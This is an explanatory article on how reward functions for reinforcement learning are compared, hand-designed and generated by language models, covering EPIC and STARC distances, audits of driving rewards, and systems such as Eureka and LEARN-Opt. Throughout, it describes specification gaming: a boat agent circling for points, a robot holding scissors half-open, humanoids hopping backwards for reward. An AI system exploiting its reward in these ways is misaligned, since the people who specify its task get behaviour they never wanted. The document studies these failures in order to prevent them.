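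S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. Suppose a designer has shaped the reward by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is. The first added term is γ times the average reward for leaving s′. Shaping lowers that average by Φ(s′), so this term cancels the bonus of γΦ(s′) for arriving there. The second added term cancels −Φ(s) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constants.

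To remove differences in scale, the experimenter computes the standard forms of both rewards on a sample of transitions and takes their Pearson correlation ρ. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change ρ.

**Take a distance.** The result is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.22.

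EPIC can detect a difference between rewards that training in one environment would miss. In one of the team's examples, two rewards for a three-by-three grid have the same best route as long as every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, only one of them makes it best to take a small penalty to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the return an agent loses under the ground-truth reward R when it follows the best policy for the other reward:

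regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the ground-truth reward. K depends on the sample and must be large enough that no transition occurs under either optimal policy more than K times as often as it does in the sample. The limit on regret is loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, and in a grid with 36 states and five actions, K can be as high as 6,480 for a uniform sample. By this formula, regret must vanish as the distance approaches zero, but a distance of 0.05 doesn't guarantee low regret by itself.

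EPIC combines states at random, so it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A handwritten formula may still return sensible values for these transitions, but a reward model learned from data was never trained on them, so its outputs are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that draws next states from a model of the environment. DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC for learned rewards in a navigation task and a robot-arm task, but it needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds to actions.

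EPIC's other weakness is that it can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward gives 10 points for the first state and 0 for the second, while another gives 5 for each. Every policy has the same expected reward under both, but the EPIC distance between them may still be nonzero. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues are unaffected by such differences, as well as by shaping and scale. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

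STARC also has a more useful guarantee. If a policy change does not lower the return under the second reward, it can lower the return under the first by at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst possible returns under the first reward. A matching lower bound means that when the distance is large, some such change causes a large loss under the first reward. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

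These guarantees assume a finite environment. In a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. They got about 0.9 for two rewards whose true distance was 0, and 1.7 for two opposite rewards. The estimates put the rewards they tested in the expected order, but nobody could use them to certify that a reward was safe. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when few transitions are available.

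### When agreement does not lead to adherence

These scores are useful only if a reward that agrees with human judgement also trains an agent that follows the specification. In the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues list the coefficient and the landing rate for every participant's reward, so this can be checked directly. The four rewards that scored below 0.62 all trained agents that never landed on the pad. Of the seven that scored 0.62 or more, four led to landing rates of at least 99%, but the other three led to rates of 60%, 17% and 0%.

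The reward with the 0% landing rate scored 0.68, higher than the 0.62 for a reward that led to a 100% landing rate. Both gave 10 points for a safe landing and subtracted 10 for a crash. The reward that failed also subtracted 0.1 for every step on which an engine ran, so braking with one engine for a hundred steps would cancel out the 10 points for landing. That may be why its agents did not learn to land, although the two rewards also weighted tilt and speed differently.

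The reward with the 17% landing rate had a different problem. It gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ordered the expert's pairs quite well, scoring 0.73, but it gives an agent that has never landed no information about what to try. The coefficient measures what a reward favours, not how easily an agent can learn from it.

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called "Mirage" to show a more dangerous failure. The agent must go around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. Mirage matches the ground-truth reward everywhere except near one distant spot, across the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured Mirage's EPIC distance from the ground truth on transitions from a randomly moving agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

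| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from scores | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than both learned rewards on the random and expert data, yet an agent trained on it performs far worse. Neither sample contains many visits to the false goal. The mixture shows the problem with Mirage because it combines the expert's trips around the wall with random detours, which produces more of those visits.

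A reward function can also agree perfectly with human preferences between recorded runs and still favour behaviour people don't want. Suppose a kitchen reward gives 10 points whenever an item enters the sink and subtracts 0.1 per step, and the episode ends once all four items are there. In every recorded run, the robot leaves delivered items alone, so the reward can rank every pair of runs as a person would and get an agreement score of 1. But a robot could deliver one apple, then repeatedly pick it up and put it back until time runs out. Each repetition takes two steps and earns 9.8 points, so in 240 steps the robot could collect over 900 points, while clearing the table earns less than 40.

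A larger random sample of trajectory pairs offers limited protection. If a reward agrees with a person on all of 148 randomly chosen pairs, it probably disagrees on fewer than about 2% of pairs drawn in the same way. But training searches for the trajectories with the highest return, so it tends to find those that the reward overvalues. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that optimising a learned reward moves the agent away from the data on which a held-out test of that reward was valid.

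People also need to judge trajectories from agents trained on the reward. Comparing one video of the robot with its apple to an ordinary run would be enough to bring the coefficient below 1. Correcting the reward automatically could be harder, because the exploit puts the worse run more than 800 points ahead. At that gap the Soft-TAC gradient is practically zero, so this pair would barely change the reward.

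## Hand-designed rewards as the baseline

The kitchen reward that lets a robot earn 900 points with one apple is an easy mistake to make, given how people usually write rewards. A designer chooses features, which are quantities a computer can measure, such as a car's speed or whether it has hit something. The designer gives each feature f a weight w and adds them up:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The designer trains an agent, watches it, changes a weight or a feature of the reward function, and trains again until the behaviour looks right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions a joking name for this process, "graduate student descent".

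Choosing features is harder than it looks. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to write a feature for a self-driving taxi's progress, starting with the share of the route it covers. A taxi that drops off every passenger halfway gets the same average score on this measure as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, although most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

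Weights are hard to set because features come in different units, and nobody knows offhand how many metres of progress should offset a hard brake. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

### A crash penalty that is too small

Suppose a driving agent loses 1 point per second, loses 10 points if it crashes, and earns 20 points for arriving. A crash ends the trip. Both penalties match those in a published reward for city driving that Knox and colleagues examined, although that reward also pays for speed. The agent can take a slow route that is always safe and lasts 60 seconds, or a fast one that lasts 30:

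- slow trip: 20 − 60 = −40
- fast trip without a crash: 20 − 30 = −10
- fast trip with a crash halfway: −15 − 10 = −25

Even a certain crash beats the slow trip by 15 points, because it ends the time penalty early.

A crash penalty above 25 puts the crash below the slow trip, but the agent still won't drive carefully. It maximises expected return, so with a crash penalty of P it takes the fast route whenever the probability of a crash is below

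p = 30 / (P + 5)

With P = 26, that is about 97%. To make the agent refuse the fast route when it crashes once in a thousand trips, the designer would need a penalty of about 30,000, a number few people would guess.

### The audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. They studied ten of these in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information. They applied eight checks:

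| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward hints at how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Returns rank two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | All 9 rewards tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
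| Loopholes | Agents learn bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing features | An outcome people care about has no term | No count |
| Redundant features | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tune the reward until training works | All 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or when episodes end | 9 of 10 papers |

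If a reward fails the check for shaping, preference order, risk tolerance or loopholes, it has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat failures on the other four checks as warnings.

To check whether rewards ranked outcomes in the preferred order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. One of the rewards that failed came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives one point per metre of progress and multiplies collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as a number from 0 to 1, by −0.00002. A total wreck therefore cancels only the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route collects about 500 points, while the parked car gets none.

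A reward can pass this check and still encourage reckless driving. One that passed, for crossing intersections, gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1 point, so trying to cross has the higher expected return as long as the risk of a crash is below about one in six.

Knox and colleagues converted the risk tolerance of each of the nine rewards into kilometres per crash. Under the strictest, driving would still be worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. Their estimate for the drunk driver is rough, and one of the rewards was for a racing game, but neither problem would explain much of so large a gap.

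Small penalties have a practical purpose, because an unskilled agent that faces a huge penalty for crashing may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its real value as the agent improves. They calculated returns without discounting, but nearly all of the papers used discounting in training, so the trained agents may have faced somewhat different trade-offs.

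The shaping check rests on an old rule that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the method to the agent. One paper's reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The rule must be applied carefully to behaviour specifications, because they are about the method. A lane-change penalty is part of what the passenger wants if the passenger has asked for few lane changes, but it is a hint, and possibly a harmful one, if the designer merely thinks that good drivers change lanes less. The formula is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the designer states the specification separately.

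### Loopholes

The mild loophole in the audit came from a racing agent. Its reward was higher near the centre of the track, so the car stayed there even where another line would have been faster.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes two better-known cases of specification gaming. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in one place to collect points and never finished the race. In the other, a textbook example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dust it collects ejects the dust to collect it again. Knox and colleagues describe a similar fault in rewards for progress. If an agent earns points for moving towards its goal and loses none for moving away, it can earn points forever by driving in circles. Potential-based shaping prevents this because the agent loses as much for moving away as it gains for moving back, apart from the effect of discounting.

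DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The boat agent did well at what its designers had asked for, so a better algorithm would probably have made it circle more efficiently.

Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect this is because designers adjusted the rewards by trial and error. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. This helps, but it only removes faults that appear during the designer's own tests.

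### What trial and error does to a reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent to avoid hunger in the food-and-water grid, where it cannot eat while thirsty. More than half of the participants were PhD students. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, and those who designed the ten best agents received another $10. The first twelve participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the others used a four-by-four one.

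Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with all the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues tested whether each reward expressed the task by calculating the best policy for it and measuring how long that policy kept the agent fed. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were as far apart as possible. Under the other 16 (53%), the policy with the highest return was worse at the task.

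One participant reasoned that the agent is best off when neither hungry nor thirsty, and worst off when both. The resulting reward gave 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. This ranks the individual states sensibly, but the agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the small grid. An agent that leaves the water to eat gains 2.7 points on the way, gains about 10 while eating until thirst returns, and loses 9 on the walk back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and only if the agent doesn't become thirsty before it reaches the food. It can earn up to 0.3 per step by staying at the water and drinking, so the best policy is never to eat.

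Most participants (83%) rated states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

They also looked for overfitting, where a reward works with the algorithm used to tune it but not with others. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted by the team's definition. This definition is broad, because it counts a participant if any discarded reward beat the final one with any of three standard algorithms by a margin of 4 steps per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that gave 0.2.

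Computer experiments support the finding more firmly. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. The rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a Kendall correlation of only 0.07. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants. Of the six correlations between pairs of algorithms, the highest was 0.25 and the rest ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Because the scores cover all of training, they partly measure how fast an agent learns, so the low correlations may overstate how much the final policies differ.

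If a paper uses an old reward as its baseline but trains on it with a different algorithm from the one the designer tuned it for, the agent may do badly even though the reward expresses the task well.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that designers make mistakes, so they change how the agent interprets the reward. A written reward usually produces good behaviour in the situations its designer had in mind. The agent should therefore treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and stay uncertain about what the designer wants in others.

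Their example is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer pictures dirt and grass, and writes a reward for getting to the target quickly and staying off the grass. After training, the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered. Inverse reward design is the problem of working out the intended reward from the written one and the training environment. It assumes that a designer with true weights w* writes the weights w̃ with probability

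P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

M̃ is the training environment, and φ̃ lists the average feature totals that an agent collects there when it follows w̃. The product w* · φ̃ measures how good the resulting behaviour is by the designer's true standards. The number β sets how competent the agent assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then turns this model of the designer into a probability for each possible w*.

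Suppose the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The training map contains no lava, so all three weights fit the written reward equally well and remain equally likely. If a shortcut across one lava cell saves 4 points' worth of steps, it is worth −6, 4 or 14 points depending on the weight. The average is 4, so an agent that maximises expected reward walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. Under that reward the shortcut is worth −6, so the robot goes around the lava.

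In the simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava feature and received only fifty raw sensor values per cell. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target.

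The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method is also slow in large environments because it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly. It can't recover the intended reward if that reward is not among the candidates. No human designers took part in the experiments.

Booth and colleagues' results partly support the idea. Many participants wrote rewards that worked only in the easy layouts, which is expected if people write rewards with certain situations in mind. But five of the 30 participants wrote rewards that failed even there, and many made the same mistake about how rewards add up. The formula above treats errors as random, so an agent that relied on it would misinterpret rewards from a designer who makes systematic errors.

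### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still study hand-written rewards. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues used rewards from Booth and colleagues' collection in their first study with practitioners.

The loop has changed little, although a language model now often takes the designer's place. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 14 published methods as variations on a single loop of proposing a reward, training, evaluating and revising. Most of the generated rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

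The benchmark also reveals faults in recent hand-written rewards. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots published in 2024, includes its own rewards for walking and crawling. The researchers scripted two robots, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the best trained policies, so the fault lies in the rewards rather than in the training. Of 67 policies that the researchers trained using automated reward design, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The only two raters were also authors of the paper, but the result from the scripted robots doesn't depend on their ratings.

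A reward can also miss what matters most to the person involved. In Assistax, a simulator for robots that help people with disabilities, one policy scored well on the built-in reward for scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Three baselines

Papers that report beating a conventional or human-written reward may mean any of three things.

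The weakest baseline is the task reward alone. In the kitchen, an agent trained on it obeys the two orders only by accident. Qian and colleagues use this baseline, which shows how often that happens. If the new reward beats it, the new reward conveys something about the orders, but almost any reward written to express them would do the same.

Another baseline is the reward that comes with a benchmark. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this the reference reward. People write these rewards, often carefully, but for the benchmark's purposes. For example, the kitchen environment gives intermediate rewards for picking up the right item, and these don't include the stool either. Roy notes that most research uses benchmark rewards, while anyone with a real application has to specify their own. A new reward may outperform the benchmark's because it states the task better, because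 it is easier to learn from, or because the benchmark's reward is a poor match for a new algorithm. If the benchmark's reward is also the fitness function, a higher score may only mean that the agent hops backward more.

The hardest baseline to beat is a reward that an expert writes and tunes for a particular specification, with terms for both kitchen orders. Only this baseline tests whether a new method can replace the expert. It also takes a lot of work, because someone has to write and tune a reward for every specification. Qian and colleagues trained agents on expert-written rewards, but as a separate demonstration that such rewards can work.

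*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* claims that rewards from systems such as Eureka typically far surpass human-written ones. Outperforming a benchmark's reward, however, would be little evidence that such a system could outperform an expert who had read the same instructions.

A fair comparison between an automated method and a human expert would give both the same number of training runs, the same algorithm and the same feedback on each result. Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four rewards in an hour, and more than half got the task wrong. A full search by one of the automated methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains 40 policies. If that method beats an expert who had four attempts, the extra attempts may explain the difference.

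## Rewards written by language models from a description

A person describes the task in words, and a language model uses the description to write the reward as a Python function, in place of the designer.

### From a task description to a trained agent

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the process into five stages:

1. The language model reads the task description and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes one or more candidate rewards. If the environment came with its own reward, the method hides it.
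2. Software checks the candidates, mainly for coding errors. A method called CARD also keeps recordings from earlier rounds and checks whether each new reward ranks the successful runs above the failed ones.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each remaining candidate.
4. The method evaluates the agents with a benchmark score, a model's judgement or a person's comments.
5. The method keeps the best reward, or several good ones, and the language model revises them in the next round.

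In one round of Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues published in 2023, the language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, and Eureka trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of its attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the reward that trained the best agent and gave the language model a record of how the value of each term in it, such as the terms for reaching and pressing, changed during training. The model used this record to revise the reward.

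Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, report similar variation in their system, LEARN-Opt. The average candidate reward function fails, so they run the whole search several times to find a good one. Large batches also help. If one reward function in ten is good, a batch of sixteen has about an 81% chance of containing at least one good one. The method still has to identify it, so the result depends on the score used to choose among the candidates.

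### What the score measures

Eureka selects rewards using a fitness function that a person has written in advance to measure task success, such as whether a pair of robot hands has opened scissors. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 29 simulated environments. Its rewards trained better agents than human-written rewards did on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The human-written rewards came from the benchmarks, and Eureka chose its own rewards using the same kind of success score that was then used to compare the two. The result does not show how the agents went about the task.

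In the kitchen example, if the score counts delivered items, Eureka would keep whichever reward gets the most items into the sink, even if the robot brushes past the stool every time it carries an egg. A designer could add the two orders to the score, but would then have to write a program that detects every violation, which is much of the work the language model was supposed to save.

Later systems try to avoid using a hand-written score. Text2Reward, also from 2023, relies on comments from a person who watches the trained agent. That person can object to the robot's route without defining how to measure it, but has to watch an agent after every round.

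In LEARN-Opt, the user describes the system and the objective in words, and language models write candidate rewards. After training, other language models receive the raw record of states and actions, devise performance measures that fit the objective, and rank the candidates by them. The method needs no score, no commentator and no access to the environment's source code, which may be secret, badly written or, for a robot in the real world, nonexistent. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, and found that cheap language models could also produce good rewards given enough attempts.

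| System | What the language model knows about the environment | What guides selection and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Source code | A success score written by a person |
| Text2Reward | Source code | A person's comments |
| LEARN-Opt | A description in words | Measures written by language models |

With LEARN-Opt's approach, the same misreading can enter both the reward and the test. A language model that applies the stool penalty only at pickups and put-downs, as in Qian and colleagues' kitchen, could also write a measure that checks only those moments. The robot would then pass the test without following most of the instruction.

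RDA uses a different judge, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and rates how far the agent completed the task from frames of a recording. In the comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, RDA gave less consistent results on humanoid robots and on robots that assist patients. Two of the researchers also had trouble judging these tasks from videos. Their ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for the assistance tasks and 0.26 for the humanoids.

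Part of the reason is that video doesn't show how hard a robot presses on an arm, and a clumsy gait makes forward speed hard to judge. The benchmark may also contribute, since its humanoid rewards gave high scores to a robot that hopped backwards. The raters agreed less about whether the movement looked natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the agent had completed the task (0.83). A method that uses a model to judge from video alone how a task was done therefore depends on a judgment that people make inconsistently.

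### Which parts of the loop help

Researchers usually test a new idea within one method and a few environments, so it is hard to tell which ideas would help elsewhere. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods under equal training budgets. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest by a clear margin. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing gains.

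The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. One was using the version of each agent from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final version. The others were summarising the feedback for the language model, showing it four turns of history, and using task success as the fitness score. Many of the more elaborate ideas, including several of the researchers' own, had small or uncertain effects.

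They then tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and settled on RDA with five simple additions. This method and a variant that selects rewards by the benchmark score took the top two places in a ranking over 21 tasks. The order stayed the same when they excluded the tasks they used during development. Much of the benefit of automated reward design therefore seems to come from repeated attempts and careful bookkeeping.

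These improvements didn't produce more natural behaviour. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 ratings for naturalness were zero, the lowest score. The two new methods had the same problem as the older ones because their selection didn't measure whether a robot walked as a person would expect.

### Fast driving and fair driving

Racing is a useful test of adherence because a driver can win by breaking the rules or being unsporting. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* starts from the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The task is to win races, and the rest of the instruction specifies how the agent should behave while doing so.

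For comparison, the researchers used GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers developed its reward over a long period. The reward's eight terms cover progress, leaving the course, hitting walls, collisions, overtaking and steering. One collision term is meant to determine which car was at fault.

The automated system gives its language model the instruction and a commented list of the variables available in the game, but no code for the game's physics. Each round then proceeds as follows:

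1. The language model describes a set of reward terms in English, then turns them into code and chooses their weights. It produces ten rewards in this way.
2. The system keeps the five rewards that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds, according to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and trains an agent on each.
3. A vision-language model compares the agents in pairs, using driving data and short video clips from the first lap or the first three minutes. The system ranks the agents by these comparisons.
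4. One of the researchers watches the top agent and writes comments. The language model can then change a weight, rewrite a term, remove one or add one.

After four rounds, the researchers trained new agents on the final reward for five times as long. They ran the full search ten times, and also ran each of two reduced versions ten times. One version generates and trains on a single reward per round, as Text2Reward does, and keeps the human comments. The other keeps the ten candidates and five agents but replaces the human comments with a language model's summary of the agent's behaviour.

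The researchers tested each agent in four-lap races against 19 cars controlled by the game, with the agent starting in last place. They measured sportsmanship and rule-following by how long the agent was in contact with other cars and how long it was off the course. They needed the second measure because some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

The researchers trained five GT Sophy agents and set the limits at the longest contact time and the longest time off the course among them. Any agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last, however fast it was.

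| | Full system | Text2Reward version | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose agents stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Passes by definition | – |
| Searches whose agents placed higher than Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Average distance to the leading car (best search for the three versions) | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

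The human expert had played the series for more than 25 years and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players.

The comparison on limits favours Sophy, because all five of its agents pass by definition. A sixth Sophy agent would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst of the six on contact time, and the same chance for time off the course. It would therefore fail between a sixth and a third of the time, so even 8 passes out of 10 is respectable. The comparison on distances favours the generated rewards, because the distances come from the best of ten searches. In seven of its ten searches, the full system did not beat Sophy's average placing.

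It is uncertain whether the full system is better than the Text2Reward version, because a difference between 10 and 8 passes could easily arise by chance. The full system also trained twenty agents during each search, compared with four for the Text2Reward version, so the extra training may account for its better results. The screening step probably contributed little. In a separate test, the coefficient did clearly better than chance at predicting which agent the model would prefer only after about 100 preferences, and each search collected only ten per round.

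The human comments made a larger difference. A gap between 10 and 3 passes would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Both versions selected agents in the same way, so the comments probably caused the gap. The agents without human comments could be fast, since the best of them stayed about as close to the leader as Sophy did, but they tended to hit other cars and leave the course.

However, the summaries that replaced the comments were neutral because the prompt told the language model not to say whether the behaviour was good or bad. A person who watched the same agent could write that it hit too many cars. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model would fail as a critic. It does suggest that the original sentence was not enough to produce good behaviour, and that the person supplied part of the specification during the search.

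The automatic comparisons were fairly close to human judgement. Ten people who knew the game judged pairs of agents from video alone, without knowing the model's judgements. They agreed with one another on 78.5% of pairs, and the model's judgements matched theirs on 74.1%, where guessing would give 50%. When the model was also given only video, its agreement with people fell to 63.0%.

The language model's rewards also covered the relevant aspects of driving. All 200 that the researchers analysed included terms for collisions, the edge of the track and forward progress, and 91% discouraged jerky driving. Fifty-five percent also rewarded the car for staying near the centre line, the kind of term that caused the racing loophole in Knox and colleagues' audit.

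The weights were harder to get right. The researchers took the final rewards from two poor searches and adjusted their weights to match the best generated reward. The adjusted rewards agreed almost perfectly with the best one on recorded driving, but in one case the retrained agents gained places and also collided more often.

The system also produced agents that race in reverse and agents that drift around corners, each from a one-sentence description and a single search. Human observers judged both successful, but the researchers make no claim about how close these agents come to the best possible driving.

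### Terms that only sound right

A reward term can relate to the task's goal and still encourage the wrong behaviour. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which two robot hands have to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward term for the scissors being open. The trained agent held them slightly open and collected the reward for as long as it could, without ever completing the task. If a small opening earns as much as a large one, the agent gains nothing by opening the scissors further and may risk dropping them.

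In another task, two hands have to lift a pot to a set position, and the language model wrote a reward term for the pot's upward speed. This speed changes abruptly whenever a finger slips or touches the pot, so the term was too noisy for the agent to learn from. It also matches the goal poorly, since a pot held still at the right height has no upward speed.

Yang and colleagues counted both kinds of failure among rewards for 20 such manipulation tasks. They ran Eureka and URDP, a later system that combines a language model's revisions with a statistical search for good reward settings. Both systems used the language model DeepSeek-V3.

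| Result of training | Eureka rewards | URDP rewards |
|---|---|---|
| High reward but little success (specification gaming) | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Reward and success both stayed near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |

The paper doesn't state how high the reward or how low the success rate had to be for a case to count as gaming, so the percentages are approximate. It also gives no corresponding figures for its own method.

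These rates are for generated rewards before selection, and a good selection step removes many of the failures. A batch of sixteen Eureka rewards would contain between one and two cases of gaming on average. If the failures were independent, about 83% of batches would contain at least one. Eureka's success score would reject the agent with the half-open scissors, because the scissors never open fully. A method without such a score depends on its judge to catch the failure.

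The gaming rate also counts only failures to complete the task. A robot that opened the scissors by stabbing the table would count as a success. The share of rewards that violate a full specification, including how the task should be done, could therefore be much higher than 10.4%.

To prevent failures of this kind, Yang and colleagues estimate which reward terms actually contribute to success. Their method has three steps:

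1. They collect about 140 rewards for 14 of the tasks, vary the weights in each reward 30 times, and train an agent on every version. This takes 4,200 training runs.
2. From the resulting success rates and recordings, they build a graph of causes. An arrow from grip force to success, for example, means that changing the reward for grip force appears to change the success rate.
3. They give the graph to the language model with a new task. The model must set the weight of any term to zero if no chain of arrows connects it to success.

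This method reached an average success rate of 0.85 without revision on six tasks left out of the graph's training data. When the language model generated the graph from the task description instead, the average fell to 0.09. The model evidently could not predict well from general knowledge which terms would work in training.

The method still generates sixteen candidates for each new task, and someone has to train and evaluate agents to find out which works best. Building the graph took roughly 50 hours on eight graphics processors, while a round of revision takes about an hour. The graph would therefore save time over a search that needs four rounds of revision per task only after about thirteen tasks.

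Yang and colleagues also tested the rewards on recordings of a real robot under human control. For each of three tasks, they compared 25 successful attempts with 25 failures. Rewards written with the graph gave the successful attempt the higher average reward in about 96% of pairs, compared with 54% for rewards written without it. They did not train the real robot on these rewards.

The rule about zero weights could do harm when a specification describes behaviour. In the kitchen, distance from the stool does not help get the eggs into the sink. If the graph measured success by deliveries alone, the language model would have to remove the term that expresses the person's order. The reward would keep that term only if the success score already included the order.

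### Weights from imagined trajectories

Most of these methods have to train agents to find out whether their weights are right. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which avoids this training. It uses a language model to choose the features, then sets their weights from preferences between invented outcomes.

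In the first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a person with an interest in the task and the other a facilitator. They list what people might care about, discard whatever the environment can't measure, and write the remaining features as Python functions. For a pandemic lockdown policy, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the restrictions. A language model also estimates the lowest and highest total each feature could reach in one episode.

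In the second stage, the program draws a random total for each feature from that feature's range. A set of these totals is an imagined trajectory, which contains no states or actions and may be physically impossible. A person or a language model compares two imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features and chooses the better one.

Suppose one imagined pandemic has 2 units of critical illness and 50 units of restrictions, and another has 3 and 10. Let each unit of illness cost a points and each unit of restrictions cost b points. If the judge prefers the first pandemic, then

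2a + 50b < 3a + 10b, so a > 40b

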